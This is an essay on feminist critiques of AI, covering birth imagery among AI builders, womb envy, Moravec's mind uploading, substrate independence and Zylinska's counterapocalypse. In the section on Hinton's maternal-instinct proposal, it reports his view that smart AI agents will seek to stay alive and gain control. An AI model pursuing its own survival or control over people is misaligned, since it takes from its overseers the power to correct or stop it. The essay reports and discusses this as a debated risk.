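Ray complained that Helmreich had never found out what Ray meant by "seed". Helmreich printed the complaint in his book *Silicon Second Nature*, and a woman scientist's 2001 review of the book quotes it at length. Ray cited Gusterson, who studied weapons scientists and, in Helmreich's summary, found their language "ultimately unconvincing as a key to their inner psychology". Cohn gave much the same warning about the language of nuclear strategists.

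The reviewer points out that "seed" is a standard computing term for the number that starts a random sequence. She also notes that Helmreich himself writes that Ray's choice of word "plants the idea" of life, and asks whether Helmreich too is thrusting potent ideas into receptive minds.

The reviewer's better objection is that Helmreich finds masculine bias whether or not a model includes sex. Some programs breed solutions to a problem by swapping pieces of code between two parents, and Helmreich complains that modelers "gleefully" describe this as heterosexual sex. He suggests that things might be different if they had started from asexual plants. Yet in Echo, a model whose creatures have no sex, he finds a masculine individual presented as a universal one. "Damned if you do, damned if you don't," the reviewer writes. Helmreich could reply that two groups of scientists may have two different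 biases, but he would still need to describe a model of reproduction that he would accept as free of both.

Helmreich's interviews are better evidence than his reading of "seed". More than nine in ten people in the field were men, and in many systems the first program was called "Adam". One researcher said he felt like God, and indeed was God, in the universe he had made. Another told Helmreich that he built artificial worlds partly out of frustration that he was not a woman and could not create life naturally. This supports the critics' claim about motive because a builder names the motive himself, though he was one man and gave it as only part of his reason.

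### Envy of the womb

Psychoanalysts call what that researcher described "womb envy". Freud had argued that girls envy boys their penises. In 1926 the psychoanalyst Karen Horney replied that her male patients showed an intense envy of pregnancy, childbirth and breastfeeding. She asked whether men's drive to create things in every field might make up for their small part in creating people. Easlea applies the same idea to physics in his account of the bomb.

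In *The Mermaid and the Minotaur* (1976), the American psychologist Dorothy Dinnerstein argued that because women do nearly all the work of caring for babies, people usually first experience helplessness in the care of a powerful woman. She thought that adults of both sexes still resent this power and accept rule by men as a refuge from it. As a remedy, she proposed that fathers share the care of infants.

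The evidence for womb envy comes largely from what patients tell analysts and from interpretations of ritual. Bruno Bettelheim, for example, argued in the 1950s that some male initiation rites imitate menstruation and birth. Some men also express such feelings outside analysis. In North American Review's *Baby Machine*, a designer describes making a wearable artificial womb with a clay fetus inside. Some fathers told her they had felt left out of the biological bond between mother and baby, and one wished he could have helped carry the load.

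But analysts interpret what their patients tell them, and an initiation rite may exist mainly to bind young men together. If envy drives men's creative work in every field, as Horney suggested, it also can't explain why some men build AI and others write symphonies. A real test would measure men's envy first, then check whether those who felt it most were more likely to go into AI than accountancy.

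Weizenbaum applied the theory to AI in the same interview with Pörksen, which took place some time after 1998. He found it striking that a man in a field dominated by men had called robots his children, and he named "uterine envy" as a driving motive alongside the delusion of playing God. His opinion carries some weight because he worked in the field, but his argument is weak because it infers a motive from one word and the speaker's sex.

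The technology journalist Kara Swisher has jokingly described AGI as "boys trying to have a baby", according to a blog post by the founder of Duckbill, an AI company. The founder wants more women to lead the field and hopes AI will lighten the load on mothers, and she wasn't using the joke to argue against the technology.

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn is more doubtful. She opens "We Did Our Best!", excerpted in *Against AI* (Chiasson, O’Gieblyn and Wheatcroft, 2026), by recalling a friend who had just had her first child. The friend asked, rhetorically, whether AI research, which is about 70 percent male, existed because men were jealous of women's ability to create life. O'Gieblyn was "not entirely convinced". While writing a book about AI, she had met plenty of researchers who confused their products with children, and the women seemed, if anything, more prone to it. Some confessed to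 maternal feelings for their machines. In a 2015 TED Talk, Fei-Fei Li traced her breakthrough in computer vision to the way children learn to see, with a photograph of her son on the screen behind her.

O'Gieblyn reports an impression, not a count, but it is a problem for the theory. Li had a son and still compared her machine to a child. A defender of the theory could say that the image expresses envy in men and experience in women. That may be so, but then we can't infer envy from the image alone, and the critic needs other evidence of it.

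The wish to create life outside women's bodies is not by itself masculine, since some women have shared it. The designer in *Baby Machine* meant her artificial womb as a warning and expected people to recoil, but young women who feared what pregnancy would do to them said they wanted one, as did some mothers who had hated being pregnant. She recalls that the feminist Shulamith Firestone had called for freeing women from "the tyranny of reproduction by every means possible". The comparison with AI is limited, because an artificial womb is not an artificial mind, and Firestone wanted to relieve women, whereas the critics suspect men of wanting to replace them.

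### Asking the machine to be the mother

On 12 August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton reversed the image of AI builders as parents, telling a conference in Las Vegas that people should hope to be the babies. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Hinton argues that any smart AI agent will develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He thinks people won't be able to dominate a smarter machine, so builders need an example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The only one he knows of is "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he concludes that builders should give AI maternal instincts.

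Hinton said that most superintelligent machines with a maternal instinct would keep it "because they don't want us to die". A machine that can rewrite itself could delete any rule its makers had given it, but one that cares about people has a reason to keep that care, since without it the machine might let them die. The argument works equally well for a father or an adoptive parent, and Hinton himself has spoken of parenting in general: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

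Critics can fairly ask why Hinton chose a mother if any devoted parent would do. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution had put enormous effort into shaping maternal instincts and that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. He also said he had held the view for only a few months. According to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity*, he counts social pressure on mothers as part of the mechanism and admits that the technical details are unclear.

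The technology writer Marie Boran calls Hinton's proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent. In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026), she argues that it assumes care is feminine and self-sacrifice is natural for women. She writes that a patriarchal society builds something dangerous and then imagines that the solution is "to bolt a woman onto it". Futurism's *Mommy Issues* adds that the idea of an inborn maternal instinct doesn't appear to have scientific support. These replies support the imagery claim well, because Hinton chose a female image that his argument didn't need.

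Boran also reports an objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard that would apply equally to an artificial father. Thagard argues that human caring depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and a simulation doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change. Hinton could answer that he needs reliable behavior rather than hormones, but he would then have to explain how to train a machine to behave reliably.

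Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. Hinton's plan would put people in the position of babies, who have very little agency, so adults might reasonably object to it even if it worked perfectly. Minsky's version of the same future was less flattering. According to Pörksen, he once said that people could be happy if robots kept them as pets.

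*AI does not need “Mothers”. It needs maturity* (2026) accuses men who built AI systems of shifting their own responsibility onto mothers. This is a little unfair to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 worried about misuse of AI and has asked the public to press governments for regulation. The piece also criticizes an easier target, Edi Rama, the Albanian prime minister, who announced that his government's AI minister, "Diella", was pregnant with 83 children, each an assistant for a member of parliament. Rama is a politician, not a builder, and his image has a mother and no father, the reverse of what critics usually find in AI.

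Hinton's proposal also fits badly with womb envy, since he wants to be cared for, not to give birth. Dinnerstein's theory can accommodate it, because an adult who remembers being helpless might well dream of a powerful mother who never lets him down. But if the theory fits a man who plays the father as well as a man who plays the baby, neither is strong evidence for it. Boran thinks the real divide is one of power, and doesn't rely on masculinity as the explanation. She thinks that even if the gender balance changed, the systems could still reflect the views of whoever can afford to build them.

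### How AI differs from the bomb

Birth words are the most obvious similarity between how bomb-makers and AI builders describe their work, but the bomb-makers used them to rank male above female. Moravec's progeny have no sex, and Moravec, Altman and Sutton do not rank sons above daughters. Their remarks therefore contain nothing comparable to the best evidence in Cohn's collection.

The comparison is weaker on secrecy. AI companies keep trade secrets, but Moravec and Altman published their family language. Unlike Harrison in his cable about the healthy son, they did not need a code, so in this respect their words are better evidence of how they saw their work.

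Both groups also link creation with destruction. The bomb-makers used the language of birth for a device meant to destroy, while AI's builders mostly want to make something useful, though some fear it will destroy people despite their intentions. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

The word "child" also suits AI better than it suited a bomb. Language models pick up human knowledge and habits from the enormous amounts of human writing they are trained on, whereas a bomb learns nothing. Moravec's 1988 picture of machines as cultural heirs now describes part of how the technology works. A builder may call such a system a child because the comparison is apt, which is a simpler explanation than envy.

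The strategists Cohn studied rarely spoke of the people their weapons would kill, while many AI builders talk openly about extinction. Cohn thought that patting a missile made it seem harmless, but Hinton uses cuteness as a warning when he compares AI to a "cute tiger cub". He told CBS News that "you should worry" unless you can be very sure the cub won't want to kill you when it grows up.

The effect Weizenbaum feared could occur even when people are open about the danger. Moravec said plainly that machines would displace humanity and looked forward to it. Calling them children may have helped some of his readers look forward to it too. This is easier to test than anything Cohn studied behind closed doors, because companies sell AI to the public. Researchers could change "progeny" to "machines" in one version of Moravec's forecast, leave the other as written, and ask readers of each how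 much they would mind being replaced.

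## Is superintelligence a wish to escape the body?

Moravec hoped to move his own mind out of his brain and into a machine, joining the artificial minds he called his "mind children." Some feminist critics see this hope as the latest form of an old ideal of reason free from the body. They argue that Western philosophers treated reason as male and the body as female, that the founders of computing later treated information as separate from matter, and that AI researchers then tried to build a mind with no bodily needs and nobody to look after.

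People use this history to support three different claims: that leaving the body behind is a culturally male ideal, that minds need bodies, and that machines without bodies cannot be very capable. Only the last can be tested against what AI does now.

### Reason and the body it left behind

The philosopher Genevieve Lloyd begins *The Man of Reason* (1984) in ancient Greece. In the sixth century BC, the Pythagoreans drew up a table of ten pairs of opposites that grouped "male" with limit, light and good, and "female" with the unlimited, the dark and the bad. Plato later compared form, which the mind can know, to a father, and matter, which it cannot, to a mother. In his *Phaedo*, Socrates describes philosophy as preparing the soul for release from its bodily prison. Plato meant everyone's body. But matter was already associated with the female, so on Lloyd's account a philosopher who left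 matter behind to gain knowledge was symbolically leaving the feminine behind too.

Lloyd's history is more complicated than the critics' summary of it. She says the Greeks modeled the mind's rule over the body on a master's rule over a slave, and that later Jewish and Christian thinkers made the link with men's rule over women explicit. Aristotle compared form and matter to male and female, but he saw the rational soul as the body's form, not its prisoner. A philosopher could therefore rank male above female without wishing to escape the body.

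Simone de Beauvoir adopted transcendence as the mark of human excellence. Genevieve Lloyd objected that it was a doubtful ideal for women because it had historically meant overcoming a body represented as feminine, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lloyd, Genevieve (1941–)*.

None of this tells us what men think or feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist History of Philosophy* (2000), Lloyd regards the maleness of reason as symbolic, not as a psychological trait that men share. Susan Bordo does offer a psychological account. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Feminist History of Philosophy* says she explains Descartes's masculine ideal of objectivity partly by a fear of women in the Europe of his day, and partly by the theory about boys and their mothers that Hallen borrowed from Chodorow. Critics who want to explain why engineers dream of uploading need something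 like Bordo's theory, which is much harder to support than Lloyd's.

The encyclopedia also considers whether feminists should reject reason if it turns out to be gendered. It says they would first have to show that reason would be different, and better, without the gendering. Doing so would mean improving the idea of reason rather than rejecting it.

### How information lost its body

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a way to measure information that does not depend on what a message means or what carries it. Choosing one of *n* equally likely messages takes log₂ *n* bits, so choosing one of eight takes three bits, whether the sender uses ink, radio or smoke.

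In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999) traces how people went from this idea to picturing information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could pass from one material to another without loss. In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), suggested that telegraphing a human being was theoretically possible. Shannon's formula doesn't support that suggestion, because it measures how much information a message carries and doesn't show that a person can be reduced to a message.

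Hayles finds the same neglect of the body in the Turing test. In the game Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. In the better-known version, the judge has to tell a human from a machine. Hayles argues that the test made intelligence a matter of manipulating symbols and left out bodily life.

Hayles also asks why Turing began his imitation game with a man and a woman. His biographer, Andrew Hodges, called that part a red herring, because a man who imitated a woman successfully would prove nothing about his sex. Hayles replies that Turing presents the man-woman and human-machine versions as parallel. On her reading, the game shows that the body in the other room need not match the body that the typed words suggest.

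Turing had a simpler reason to hide the players, since a judge who could see the machine would know at once which player it was. Near the end of the same paper he suggests giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaching it English, so he had not decided that minds could do without bodies. His life also complicates any reading of the test as masculine. A British court convicted him for his homosexuality and ordered hormone treatment. Hodges suggests that a machine communicating only by teleprinter resembled Turing's ideal for his own life, in which others would leave him alone to deal with the world by argument. A man punished for what he does with his body may want to be judged by his words for reasons that have nothing to do with looking down on women.

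Hayles's larger target is the "liberal humanist subject", the free and rational individual of Enlightenment thought, who she says "possessed a body but was not usually represented as being a body". She argues that philosophers could call this individual universal only by leaving out sex and race. For an extreme example of treating the body as something to master, she cites Gillian Brown's study of anorexia, in which a sufferer describes her body as a kingdom where "you are the tyrant". Anorexia affects many more women than men, so the ideal of mastering the body is not confined to men, even if the culture treats it as male.

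### A mind with nobody to feed

Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) applies the argument to AI itself, using two projects from the 1980s. The first, Cyc, was Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by having staff enter huge numbers of everyday facts and rules by hand. Its builders wanted it to contain what everybody knows. Adam concluded that "everybody" meant people like the builders, educated professionals whose perspective was treated as neutral. She also objected that Cyc stored facts and not skills. Entering every known fact about babies, for example, would not give it the skill of soothing one.

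The second project, Soar, treats thinking as a search. The program has a goal, a current state, and operations that turn one state into another. When its rules don't settle which operation to choose, it creates a subgoal of resolving the choice, then stores the result as a new rule. The theory behind Soar drew on earlier experiments by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on chess, logic and number puzzles. Adam pointed out that the researchers had drawn conclusions about human thought in general from a small group of technically educated male students at an American university.

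This is a good objection to Soar as a theory of how people think. It is weaker against Soar as a machine, because a method that solves a puzzle works no matter whose thinking inspired it.

Adam also objected that these models leave out dependence, since nobody in them gets hungry or has to feed someone who is. She argued that men could live as if they were pure minds because women looked after bodies, including the men's. This explains how philosophers overlooked the body without assuming that they hated it. But today's leading systems did not grow out of Cyc or Soar. They learn from enormous amounts of text by many kinds of people, so her findings about whose knowledge the builders chose do not automatically apply to them.

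### Moravec's surgeon

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) uses a thought experiment to argue for leaving the brain. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake, scans a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that behaves as the clump does, and connects the program to the surrounding brain. The patient holds a button that switches between the neurons and the program. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon leaves the program connected and removes the neurons. The surgeon repeats this, clump by clump, until the skull is empty. The patient has never lost consciousness or even a train of thought, so Moravec concludes that the mind has moved into the computer. The surgeon then disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one, in a color the patient chooses.

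In the version of mind uploading in *Mind Children*, the abandoned body "goes into spasms and dies". A reader does not have to be a feminist to recoil from this. The physicist Roger Penrose quoted the passage in a review for The New York Review of Books and called the vision horrific.

Hayles says her book began with the same scene, "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". In her summary, the surgeon purees the brain, and the patient "wakens" to find his consciousness unchanged. She asks how anyone so intelligent could believe that consciousness would survive such a change of medium. But Moravec's patient stays awake throughout and tests every replacement. Moravec treats this as evidence that nobody has died, because a patient who woke up afterwards could be a new person with the old one's memories. Hayles's summary leaves out this part of the story, which was meant to answer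 her question.

Her account of his attitude to the body is better supported. Moravec calls the body "jelly" and "meat", and he admits that his position has "clear dualistic implications", meaning it treats mind and body as separable. But he never calls the body feminine, and the reasons he gives for leaving it are competitive. In *After Life* (1989), he says that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk. It would also be odd to call the wish masculine in one of the stories he describes, Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which an old woman with advancing senility programs replacements for her failing abilities, hoping to live on in a computer network.

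A few years later, Moravec (1992) concluded in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that an uploaded human would need at least a simulated body to stay sane, because people start to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank. He estimated that storing a brain would take 10¹⁵ bits, and that adding a body and its surroundings would take about 10¹⁸. By these figures, the body and its surroundings would take up 99.9 percent of the storage for an uploaded person.

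Moravec expected the simulated body of an uploaded human to be a serious handicap. Among programs that had never had bodies, the uploaded human would be like someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, people would strip away the simulated body and then the habits of thought that went with it, until the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". So Moravec agrees with Hayles that a human being without any kind of body is no longer human. But he expected the bodiless mind to be wonderful, while she hopes for a future that "recognizes and celebrates finitude".

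### Could a mind run on something else?

The surgeon story relies on substrate independence, the thesis that a mind could run on any suitable material. This thesis usually rests on functionalism, the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is what causes it and what it causes. An abacus and a computer chip can both add because addition depends on the pattern of steps, not the material. If beliefs and pains are like addition in this respect, a system without neurons could have them too.

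Chalmers uses the idea of gradual replacement in an argument about consciousness. Suppose a surgeon swaps a person's neurons, one at a time, for artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behavior cannot change, because the muscles receive the same signals as before. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to vanish suddenly with the loss of a single neuron, or fade while the person sincerely insisted that everything was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both very implausible, so he concludes that consciousness depends on how the parts are organized, not on what they are made of.

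One objection is that no artificial part could do everything a neuron does. Neurons respond to hormones and other chemistry, as Thagard's objection to artificial caring implies, so a faithful copy might have to include much of the body. Another objection is that Moravec's button can't show that the patient's experience is preserved. An accurate program sends the same signals to the patient's mouth, so the patient will report no difference even if some experience has gone. The philosopher John Searle objected more generally that simulating a thing does not produce it, just as a computer model of a storm does not make anyone wet.

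Even if substrate independence is true, it doesn't follow that the patient survives. To reach that conclusion, Moravec also needs "pattern identity", the view that a person is a pattern and process, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compares a person to a sentence, which stays the same however many books it appears in. He thinks that if a machine made two copies of him and someone destroyed one immediately, nobody would have died. But if both copies lived separate lives for a year first, he thinks destroying either would be murder. Someone could reject pattern identity and still think that a machine can have a mind.

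Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs none of these theses, since it does not require the machine to be conscious or to be a continuation of any person. As Searle observed, a computer simulation of a storm makes nobody wet, but a correct proof produced by a computer is still a proof.

### What machines without bodies can do

For a long time, it was reasonable to expect that machines would need bodies to become very capable. Even Moravec, the most famous advocate of leaving the body, expected the fastest progress to come from robots that had to see and move in the real world, as animals do. In *After Life* he complained that AI programs had no real knowledge of their subjects. Given the symptoms of a broken-down car, he wrote, a medical program would probably prescribe an antibiotic.

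He lost the bet. The research organization METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and reports that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software work, which a model can do without arms or legs.

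On 20 November 2026, the day METR published this report, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture the next day.

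Alpöge has a body, and he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to the one that worked, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the claim that machines without bodies cannot be very capable is false, unless "capable" means capable of physical work.

METR's results also show weaknesses in the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The simpler explanation is that developers improve models by rewarding success, which is harder to do when nobody can quickly judge what counts as success. A defender of embodiment might instead say that good judgment comes from living in the world, but scoring a philosophical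 argument does not require physical action.

A better reply is that these systems learned from people who have bodies. Almost all of a language model's information about hunger came from people who had been hungry. This may well be true, and it may mean that no such model could have existed without embodied people. But anyone who makes this reply still concedes that the model itself can do a great deal without a body.

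The claim that minds need bodies also survives, because it concerns what a mind is, not what a machine can do. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Hipólito, Winkle and Lie, 2023) starts from enactivism, which holds that cognition is an organism's embodied interaction with its environment. By that definition, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without cognition. Some readers will take this as a reason to drop the definition, and others as a sign that mathematics needs less of a mind than people had supposed.

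These results also don't affect the claim that leaving the body is a culturally male ideal, because the evidence for that claim comes from texts such as the Pythagorean table. Similarly, the fact that airplanes fly doesn't show whether early aviators thought of flying as manly. AI's success may even make the cultural question more pressing, because models are strongest at formal tasks with checkable answers, which are much like the "hard" intelligence that *Rebuilding Trust* says people code as masculine.

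### Feminists who would leave biology behind

Some feminists think the wish to escape biology is a good one and should not be left to men. Unlike Hayles, who wants to return attention to the body, Shulamith Firestone argued in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that women's subordination began in the body, with their part in reproduction. She thought equal laws would not be enough because the cause was biological, so she called for artificial reproduction and machines that would take over work.

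Xenofeminism, a movement founded by the collective Laboria Cuboniks, revived this position in 2015. Its manifesto proposes using existing technologies to re-engineer the world. It also defends reason, arguing that to call reason patriarchal by nature is "to concede defeat". Lloyd could agree, since she never said reason was male by nature.

Olivia Lucca Fraser, a member of the collective, applied these ideas to AGI in a talk published by Glass Bead. She observes that AGI is almost mythic among accelerationists, who want to speed up technological change to transform society. For many of them it stands for an "emancipation of intelligence", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Those on the right see it as a way out of society, and those on the left as a more rational way of running it. Fraser asks what it should mean for feminists. She starts from Firestone's principle that nobody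 may use "nature" to justify an injustice, and her long-term aim is a world in which sexual difference has no political significance. But she gives no reason to expect that AGI would serve this aim, and a company could build a very intelligent machine without changing the position of women.

SFMOMA's *Contextualizing the Cyborg* (2018) accuses xenofeminists of believing in a "technofix" and of ignoring Firestone, though the second charge doesn't fit Fraser. The essay also recalls the cyberfeminists of the 1990s, who hoped that people could leave sex and race behind by adopting new identities online. But the old hierarchies moved online too. One of the joking "Rules of the Internet" on the message board 4chan was that there are no girls on the internet. When users couldn't see a body, they assumed a male one, much as Hayles would have predicted.

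Feminist philosophers have long argued over abstraction. A review essay in The New York Review of Books describes some who wanted to stop demanding objectivity altogether, partly because they connected detachment with male contempt for emotion and the body. The reviewer sees considerable merit in some of their ideas but calls the campaign an "assault on reason".

Donna Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985) belongs to neither camp. Haraway meant her cyborg, part human and part machine, to free feminists from the idea that women are naturally close to the earth. She described both organisms and machines as "coded texts" that people could rewrite. This is close to the view of information that alarmed Hayles in Moravec's work, but Haraway used it to mix bodies with machines rather than to leave bodies behind.

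In *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, 2026), Meghan O'Gieblyn finds that the cyborg no longer shocks anyone. In the 1980s, a body that joined metal to flesh seemed monstrous. Today people talk to an intelligence that seems to be everywhere and nowhere, and O'Gieblyn thinks the wraith, a ghostly double that passes through walls, is a more fitting monster. She has in mind the deepfakes that put real women's faces and voices into pornography without their consent.

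O'Gieblyn also argues that AI's ghostly appearance hides the people who make it work. Some contract workers in the Global South earn two dollars an hour for labeling training data, and freelancers in North America do similar work from home. The New York Times profiled some of these freelancers in 2024, including a flight attendant on unpaid maternity leave, who was photographed reading to her toddler. This is Adam's complaint about dependence in a new setting, and improving the models would not resolve it, because it concerns who does the work and what they are paid. O'Gieblyn admits that Haraway offered few concrete suggestions for using such technology for feminist ends. She values the manifesto for its wild speculation, and thinks that AI trained on the past is poorly suited to imagining a different future.

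## What is the feminist counterapocalypse?

The feminist counterapocalypse is Joanna Zylinska's answer to stories in which the world is about to end and technology will rescue some people. She agrees that the planet is in serious trouble, but she thinks stories that offer only doom or rescue leave most people with nothing to do. She wants people to imagine more modest futures on Earth. She took the term from the American theologian Catherine Keller, who argues that the Book of Revelation shapes how people think about the future even if they have never read it.

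### The apocalypse habit

Like Easlea and Cohn, Keller started from nuclear weapons. In *Facing Apocalypse*, she recalls that fear of nuclear war first drove her to study Christian ideas about the end of the world. Ronald Reagan was friendly with Hal Lindsey, who wrote *The Late Great Planet Earth*, a popular book of biblical prophecy, and she writes that both men expected a nuclear war to bring on the end times while they were alive. A president who sees nuclear war as part of God's plan has less reason to prevent one, so expecting the end of the world can help bring it about.

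Keller uses "apocalypse habit" to mean the tendency to treat the end as a foregone conclusion, which doesn't require religion. In an overview of her book, Keller (2022) describes two groups that do nothing about climate change: conservative Christians who deny or ignore the problem because they expect Christ to return soon, and secular progressives who despair because they have decided it is too late to act.

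Revelation also divides women into types. A woman clothed with the sun suffers in labor while a dragon threatens her, the Roman economy appears as the prostitute Babylon, and the redeemed city arrives as a bride. Keller finds the book misogynist, but she decided she couldn't discard it, because campaigners against slavery and for women's rights had drawn on its hope for a new heaven and earth. Gasson-Gardner, Goodwin, Prewitt-Davis and colleagues (2018) add in *Catherine Keller* that opponents of these campaigns had their own apocalypse, in which "Jezebel" would destroy white Christian America. Keller even found apocalyptic thinking among feminists, some of whom talked as if new theories about the self would end feminism.

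Keller's alternative, set out in *Apocalypse Now and Then* (1996), keeps Revelation's demand for justice but gives up its certainty about the ending. In a passage that Zylinska quotes, Keller writes that a counter-apocalypse "recognizes itself as a kind of apocalypticism". It ironically imitates the original's solemn tone to interrupt it. Keller points out that the Greek word *apokalypsis* means an unveiling, and that Revelation ends with a city coming down to earth, not with the destruction of everything. She reads its author as describing patterns of imperial power that may recur, rather than predicting events.

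Keller's hope rests partly on her belief in a God who offers possibilities but doesn't control what happens, so the future is always open. Someone who believes in a fixed divine plan will reject this, but could still accept that people don't know how things will turn out. That uncertainty is enough to make both complacency and despair premature.

### Adam without Eve

Early in *The End of Man* (2018), Zylinska discusses the "tragic worldview", in which people know they will die and cannot accept it. Her source is Wojciech Załuski, a conservative Catholic philosopher. On his account, early humans felt part of nature and saw death as a small interruption in a life that went on around them. As people came to think of themselves as separate individuals, death became a tragedy, and Christianity answered it with the promise of eternal life.

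Załuski regards this separation from nature as growing up, but Zylinska thinks it required the figure she calls "Man" to disown his kinship with women, animals and even microbes. Her claim about how a whole culture came to think rests on a history of prehistoric minds that nobody can check. Women also know that they will die, so the fear of death alone cannot explain why the wish for rescue would take a masculine form.

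Zylinska uses the term "Project Man 2.0" for people looking to engineers for the rescue they once expected from God. Her first example has little to do with AI. In *The God Species*, the environmental journalist Mark Lynas retells an experiment by the geneticist Craig Venter as a new Book of Genesis, in which Man says "Let there be life". In 2010 Venter's team made a bacterial genome in the laboratory, and a cell carrying it began to reproduce. Zylinska points out that the team hadn't created life from scratch, because they had put the genome into an existing cell after removing its DNA. Lynas's version credits the man and leaves out the cell, much as the old theory that children come from the male seed left out the mother.

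She concludes that in Lynas's paradise "there is just Adam", with no God, no serpent and no Eve. Everyone there wants the same thing because everyone is a copy of Man. Her political complaint is that Lynas writes as if humanity were one person managing one planet, which hides the fact that new technology will benefit some people and harm others. This is a good objection to his "we", and it doesn't depend on his mention of Genesis. It doesn't affect his case for nuclear power, which is based on emissions and costs.

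Zylinska turns to AI through the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Homo Deus* (2016) argues that the richer parts of the world have largely brought famine, plague and war under control and will now try to overcome death. He cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and concludes that "equality is out—immortality is in". Zylinska comments that a "fantasy of immaculate conception" is about to come true, with venture capitalists as "fathers of immortality". The image is muddled. In Catholic doctrine, the Immaculate Conception means that Mary, who had two parents, was conceived without original sin. If Zylinska means the virgin birth, that involves a mother and no human father, the opposite of what her image needs.

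Zylinska's other criticism of Harari is better. He says that humans owe their success to cooperation, but the survivor he imagines is a self-contained individual with replaceable organs, and he says little about the people such a person would depend on. Harari could reply that he is describing what investors want, not recommending it. Zylinska partly grants this, since she finds him mostly neutral and sometimes ironic.

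### Rockets, walls and simulations

If the upgrade fails or takes too long, Man can leave Earth. In 2016 Elon Musk told a space congress in Mexico that humanity could either stay on Earth and eventually die out or become a "multi-planetary species". He wanted a million people on Mars within 40 to 100 years, starting in 2022, and said the first travelers must be "prepared to die". Zylinska calls his pictures of hard, round-headed rockets piercing a soft pink atmosphere "CGI space porn of the highest caliber". But rockets are long and pointed because they have to get through air, and Musk's reason for going, that a species on two planets is harder to wipe out, doesn't depend on their shape.

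She makes a more serious point about the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also thought that humanity had no future unless it went into space. She draws on Hélène Mialet's study of how Hawking worked. He relied on nurses, assistants, students and a speech synthesizer, though the public saw him as a pure mind that had risen above its body. Mialet regards him as an extreme case of how famous scientists have always worked, relying on wives, secretaries and cleaners whom the public did not see. The bold pioneer on Mars would likewise depend on other people, even for air.

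Zylinska uses the word "encystment" for withdrawing from the world without physically leaving. The term comes from the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, whose *Summa Technologiae* she translated. Lem imagined a civilization that receives more information than it can handle and seals itself inside an artificial world. Zylinska applies the word to border walls, Brexit and white nationalists who want separate territories. She suggests that talk of human extinction has fed their fear that white people are dying out, but offers no evidence that it has. Donald Trump, one of her main examples, has called climate change a hoax, so climate scientists' warnings are unlikely to be the source of his anxieties.

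Her last escape route is the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the world we know is a computer simulation. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with enormously greater technology.
2. Posthuman civilizations hardly ever run many simulations of their own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

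Suppose one civilization in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, and each of those runs a million simulations of its past. There are then 10,000 simulated histories for every original one, so people who can't tell which kind they live in should bet that theirs is simulated. They can avoid that bet only if the share of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage is extremely small, which is the first option, or if the number of simulations each one runs is extremely small, which is the second.

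Zylinska calls Bostrom's three options a "credo" and the simulation hypothesis a kind of time travel "without relocation or expense". She thinks the hypothesis comforts the rich and powerful because it lets them believe that everything will change while they stay in charge. But Bostrom was not stating a creed, and as she notes, he didn't choose the third option. His first option, extinction, comforts no one, and the third isn't very comforting either. She quotes his remark that the simulators could watch everything we do and interfere whenever they liked, which would leave a billionaire as vulnerable as anyone else.

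Her stronger objection is to substrate independence, which Bostrom assumes. Like Hayles, she doubts that a life can be moved from its body into another medium. However, she describes the assumption as a claim about life, and Bostrom only needs a claim about minds. A living cell may need carbon even if a mind does not, so she also needs to argue that only living things can have experiences.

### Whom she blames

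Zylinska has said from the start that the gendered tone of these stories troubles her more than the sex of the people who tell them. She uses "the end of man" to mean that the white Christian man will stop being the main character of history. In an interview in The Believer's *Eco-Thoughts*, she adds that she neither predicts nor wishes for the extinction of white men.

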